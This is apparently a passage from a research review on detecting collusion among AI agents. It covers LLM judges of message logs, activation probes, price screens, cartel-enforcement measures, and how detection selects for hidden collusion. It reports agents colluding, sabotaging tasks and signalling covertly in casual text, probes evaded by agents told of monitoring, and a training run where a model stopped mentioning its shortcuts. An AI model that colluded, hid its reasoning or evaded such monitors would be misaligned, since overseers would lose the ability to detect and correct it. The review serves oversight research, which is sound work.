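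In the hospital task, the damage depended on the model and on who was in the coalition. On a scale from 0 to 1, department agents told to sabotage the team raised the team's overall regret to between 0.13 and 0.20 with GPT models, but only to 0.07 with Kimi K2. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies raised it to as much as 0.30. When a coalition with the supplies agent tried to benefit itself without being noticed, overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as for honest teams, so an overseer would have to compare individual agents to find the collusion. Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents to compare, but an overseer of 100 agents would have 4,950 possible pairs to check.

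Competition authorities look for patterns that competition rarely produces, because they usually have no scoring rule from which to calculate an honest result. Idowu and colleagues describe screens for electricity markets that check whether prices are unusually close together and whether several generators withhold capacity at the same time. Screens for public procurement measure the spread of bids and check whether firms take turns winning. Four equally competitive firms would win eight contracts in a repeating order by chance only about once in 2,700 times. Some screens trained on cartels in one country have also worked in others, and newer ones can help even when only some bidders collude.

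These screens may work less well on AI agents, because copies of one model can choose similar prices without colluding. The overseer would need to know how alike the copies behave when they act independently, and nobody has measured this for many new uses of AI. Even in human markets, a suspicious pattern is normally a reason to investigate rather than proof of collusion.

### Reading the messages

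An overseer can have a language model read the agents' logs and rate how collusive they look. Nakamura and colleagues used such a judge alongside their regret measures, and the two often gave conflicting results. Across the 19 models, the correlation between changes in the judge's score and changes in the coalition advantage was slightly negative. Some agents planned to collude but then acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked innocent.

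The judge's scores may also reflect writing style. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely, and its score did not change when it got a private channel. Models whose scores rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were wordier and coordinated more readily.

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested judges on simulated committees of three to eight agents. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted for one of two options. In 1,000 runs, some agents had secret instructions to steer the vote towards the option the evidence did not support.

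Mohsin and Rahman report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen colluding case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Two judges scored 0.97 when they could see the votes but only 0.67 before the vote. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so the judges had little to find. Most of these silent attempts failed, and they made up only 19% of all successful attempts.

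Two studies tested whether reading messages can reveal collusion in the game where agents approve each other's unchecked work, and their results appear to conflict. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), agents stated their collusive reasoning in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes. Mohsin and Rahman found that a simple word-counting program identified collusion in this game with an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents discussed it openly. The results probably differ because Rose and colleagues looked at how agents justified and later reflected on their verdicts, while the word-counting program analyzed what the agents had said to each other. A judge may therefore need the whole record to detect collusion.

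Even the whole record may not be enough to detect collusion, because agents can hide information in ordinary-looking text. Rose and colleagues tested this with a card game in which two partners signalled through casual conversation. Claude Sonnet detected only 11 of 20 colluding games, although it had seen examples of collusion from committee discussions.

### Testing whether a group acts as one agent

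A group can behave like a single agent with a goal that none of its members has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives mathematical conditions under which this description is justified. One of its examples is the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning. The critic learns to predict the reward for each action, and the actor learns to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. Together they behave like an agent that maximises the actual reward, although neither does so directly.

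Some descriptions of a group as a single agent with a goal don't help predict what the group will do. For example, an agent that is indifferent to every outcome could rationally do anything. Jørgensen and colleagues require the supposed goal to explain the agent's behaviour in every situation the model allows, and they call the agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between situations. A tester therefore has to change the situation and check whether the group responds as a single agent with that goal would.

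For example, an overseer might see two sellers charging 16 but not know their costs. If each unit costs them about 16, competition will keep the price there even if buyers become willing to pay 18. If the sellers instead raise the price to 18, they are behaving as a single owner of both firms would.

This test misses partial collusion. Sellers with a cost of 10 could collude on a price of 12 and keep it there when buyers become willing to pay more. The test can also flag an excellent hospital team, which may well act as one agent for its patients' benefit, so the overseer still has to check whether the group's goal harms outsiders. Jørgensen and colleagues apply their theory to actor-critic systems and voting rules, but its usefulness for catching colluding language models is untested.

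A simpler causal test is to rerun the situation without the agents' messages. If the harmful behaviour stops, the messages probably helped cause it. But if it continues, the agents may still be colluding, as Anthropic's pricing agents were when they matched prices through public listings.

### Looking inside the models

A probe is a small program trained to recognise patterns in a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces as it processes text. Rose and colleagues trained probes on four open models, using committees of four agents in which two had instructions to collude. They then tested the probes, without further training, on the card game and on up to six other tasks per model, including sabotaging code reviews and manipulating a share price. The table shows the AUROC of the best of five ways to combine the agents' probe results.

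| Model | Committees | Other tasks | Card game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The probes detected the hidden signals in the card game much better than the judge did. But these figures overstate how well an overseer would do, because an overseer would not know in advance which method was best. With GPT-OSS, measuring how similar the agents' activations were scored 0.99 in the card game, while comparing the two most suspicious agents with the other two scored 0.40. On the other tasks, with Qwen3, the second method was the best and the first was no better than chance.

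A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many colluding groups if it must rarely flag honest ones. When Rose and colleagues limited false alarms to 1% of honest groups, their best method caught only 38% of colluding groups on the other tasks.

Mohsin and Rahman raise the more serious problem that a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction to collude, because every colluder in the training committees had one and no honest agent did. They added agents that received the instruction and refused it, and the original type of probe could not distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46).

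The researchers then trained two better probes. They trained the first to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones and from those that refused to collude, and the second on agents that all had the same instruction but could choose whether to join the collusion.

| What the probe had to distinguish | Probe trained on colluders and refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
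| The same agents, after removing the instruction and private messages | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join from agents that chose not to | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents fine-tuned to collude from agents fine-tuned to be honest | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The first probe relies mostly on the instruction, though some of its drop to 0.61 may be due to the unfamiliar input. The second comes closer to detecting the decision to collude, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught 45% of attempts, while the first caught 86%.

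The last row is encouraging because these agents had no instruction to collude that a probe could detect. They had learned to collude through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. But the examples were messages from agents that had been instructed to collude, and the probes may have picked up some trace of those messages.

Collusion that agents develop by themselves is harder to detect. In the game with unchecked approvals, Mohsin and Rahman's probe detected collusion no better than chance. The best of Rose and colleagues' five methods scored 0.73 on the same kind of game, but three scored close to 0.5.

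Probes may also need adjustment when agents change tasks or know about the monitoring. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committees to code review, it still ranked colluders above honest agents, but it raised false alarms 2.5% of the time instead of 1%. Telling agents that a monitor was reading their activations reduced the share of collusion attempts the probe caught from 87% to 71%. Also telling colluders to evade the monitor reduced the share to 55%. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss. Mohsin and Rahman only told agents to evade the probe and did not test agents trained to do so.

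Activation tests also require access to every agent's internal state. A developer has this access for its own models, but a customer or regulator using a commercial model usually does not.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 groups collude, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest groups. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

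| Test | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Catches 45%, wrongly flags 1% (Mohsin and Rahman's free-choice probe) | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| Catches 38%, wrongly flags 1% (Rose and colleagues' best method on other tasks) | 38 | 99 | 28% |
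| The first test, then an independent second test of equal accuracy | 81 | 25 | 77% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few colluders. A second test helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two price screens that both misclassify similar copies as colluders would flag many of the same honest groups, whereas a price screen and a message judge are less likely to do so.

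Alarms from the same test are more likely to be correct where collusion is common. If 20% of groups collude, 82% of alarms are correct. An overseer with limited time should therefore start with settings that give agents a strong reason to collude, such as tasks they cannot complete honestly.

Most alarms can still be useful if the response is mild. Idowu and colleagues suggest closer scrutiny when evidence is weak, restricted communication when it is moderate, and punishment only when it is strong.

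### Measures borrowed from cartel enforcement

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against human collusion into five groups and suggest a version of each for AI agents:

| Measure | Human example | Version for AI agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Lower scores, loss of tools, or exclusion | A developer can release a slightly altered copy with a clean record |
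| Leniency for informers | The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel | Immunity or a reward for the first agent to report | Agents may file false reports or not recognise what they are doing as collusion |
| Monitoring | Regulators screen electricity bids | Complete logs, random audits, and separate overseer agents | Agents may learn to avoid known tests |
| Market design | Firms submit sealed bids | Less communication, delayed information about rivals, and a mix of different models | The limits can also prevent useful cooperation |
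| Governance | Independent observers attend bid evaluations | Separate teams for building agents and setting alarm thresholds, and an off switch for people | People cannot review millions of interactions |

Some sanctions can be applied without proving that agents agreed to collude. In an experiment by Chica and colleagues, described by Idowu and colleagues, pricing programs paid a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. Programs that all charged the same high price would not exceed the average and so would avoid the penalty, which probably worked by discouraging each program from being the first to raise its price. Fines in the simulated market described earlier also reduced collusion.

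Leniency gives each member of a cartel a reason to betray the others. If continued collusion would earn an agent 3,000 points, a reward of 3,500 for the first report makes reporting the better choice even if its partner would stay silent. But the fine on the partner must be larger than the reward plus the profits the two have already made. Otherwise, they can gain by colluding and then taking turns reporting each other.

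Leniency also works only if the agents have separate interests. If a developer scores two agents as a team, the reporter shares its partner's fine, so neither has a reason to report first. A team score can make agents help each other, as Muir's hens came to do, but it prevents leniency from breaking up a conspiracy.

Market designers try to prevent collusion from starting or lasting. In a sealed-bid auction, a firm can secretly undercut its cartel and win before the others can react. New competitors can also disrupt collusion. Three French mobile operators had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012 and forced them to compete. Idowu and colleagues cite research in which larger numbers of AI agents and a mix of algorithms reduced collusion.

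These measures can interfere with each other. Restricting communication may stop agents from forming a cartel, but it can also keep an agent from reporting one.

### How detection selects for hidden collusion

Anderson argues that removing colluding groups leaves behind those that are hardest to find. If so, a detector will catch a smaller share of the remaining groups in each round. Suppose there are 1,000 colluding groups, of which 900 are easy to detect and 100 are hard, and an overseer removes 90% of the easy groups and 20% of the hard ones in every round. The overseer would remove 83% of the groups in the first round, but only 57% of the remaining groups in the second.

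| | Easy to detect | Hard to detect | Hard groups' share | Groups caught in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | 10% | – |
| After one round | 90 | 80 | 47% | 830 |
| After two rounds | 9 | 64 | 88% | 97 |
| After three rounds | 1 | 51 | 98% | 21 |

Detection works here in one sense, because more than nine in ten colluding groups are gone after two rounds. But the test caught 83% of the colluding groups in the first round and only 29% in the third, so an overseer who looks only at the number caught might wrongly think that the problem has almost disappeared.

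What happens next depends on the score. Suppose the developer fills the empty places with copies of the surviving groups, and a colluding group leaves w times as many copies as an honest one. Ignoring false alarms, colluding groups become more common relative to honest ones if

**share that escapes detection × w > 1**

A tenth of the easy groups escape the detector each round, so they spread only if w is more than 10. Four fifths of the hard groups, whose collusion is hidden, escape it, so they spread if w is more than 1.25, which means a score advantage of more than 25%.

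Google observed a similar change while training a single model, according to a passage from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

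In a comparable run where the training signal no longer covered the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The evidence comes from one small run and concerns a single model's shortcuts rather than collusion, but similar penalties could teach colluding agents to stop mentioning their agreements.

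One response is to keep some detectors out of training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this run as an example of why. This makes the reasoning more likely to remain useful as evidence. A developer could similarly train agents against one detector and reserve a different kind, such as an activation probe, for checking the result.

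A detector that isn't used in training can still create selection pressure if the developer discards every model that fails and trains another. Suppose the detector catches 90% of colluding models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If half of the models that training produces are colluders, about 10% of the models that pass will be colluders. But if training always produces colluders, every model that passes is a colluder the detector missed. When a model fails, the developer should find out what in the training caused the problem before trying again.

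A second response is to change the score so that colluding no longer produces more copies. If w is 1, even the hard groups in the example become 20% rarer each round, although the detector misses most of them. Luo and colleagues did this by rewarding agents according to the evidence behind each verdict.

A better score can also discourage collusion without identifying the colluders. In the false-paperwork example, the overseer could ask customers how many hours they lost and subtract those hours from the score of the pair that handled the form. Agents could then gain from false paperwork only if they hid much of the loss from the customers too, which would be difficult because the customers have to do the missing work themselves.
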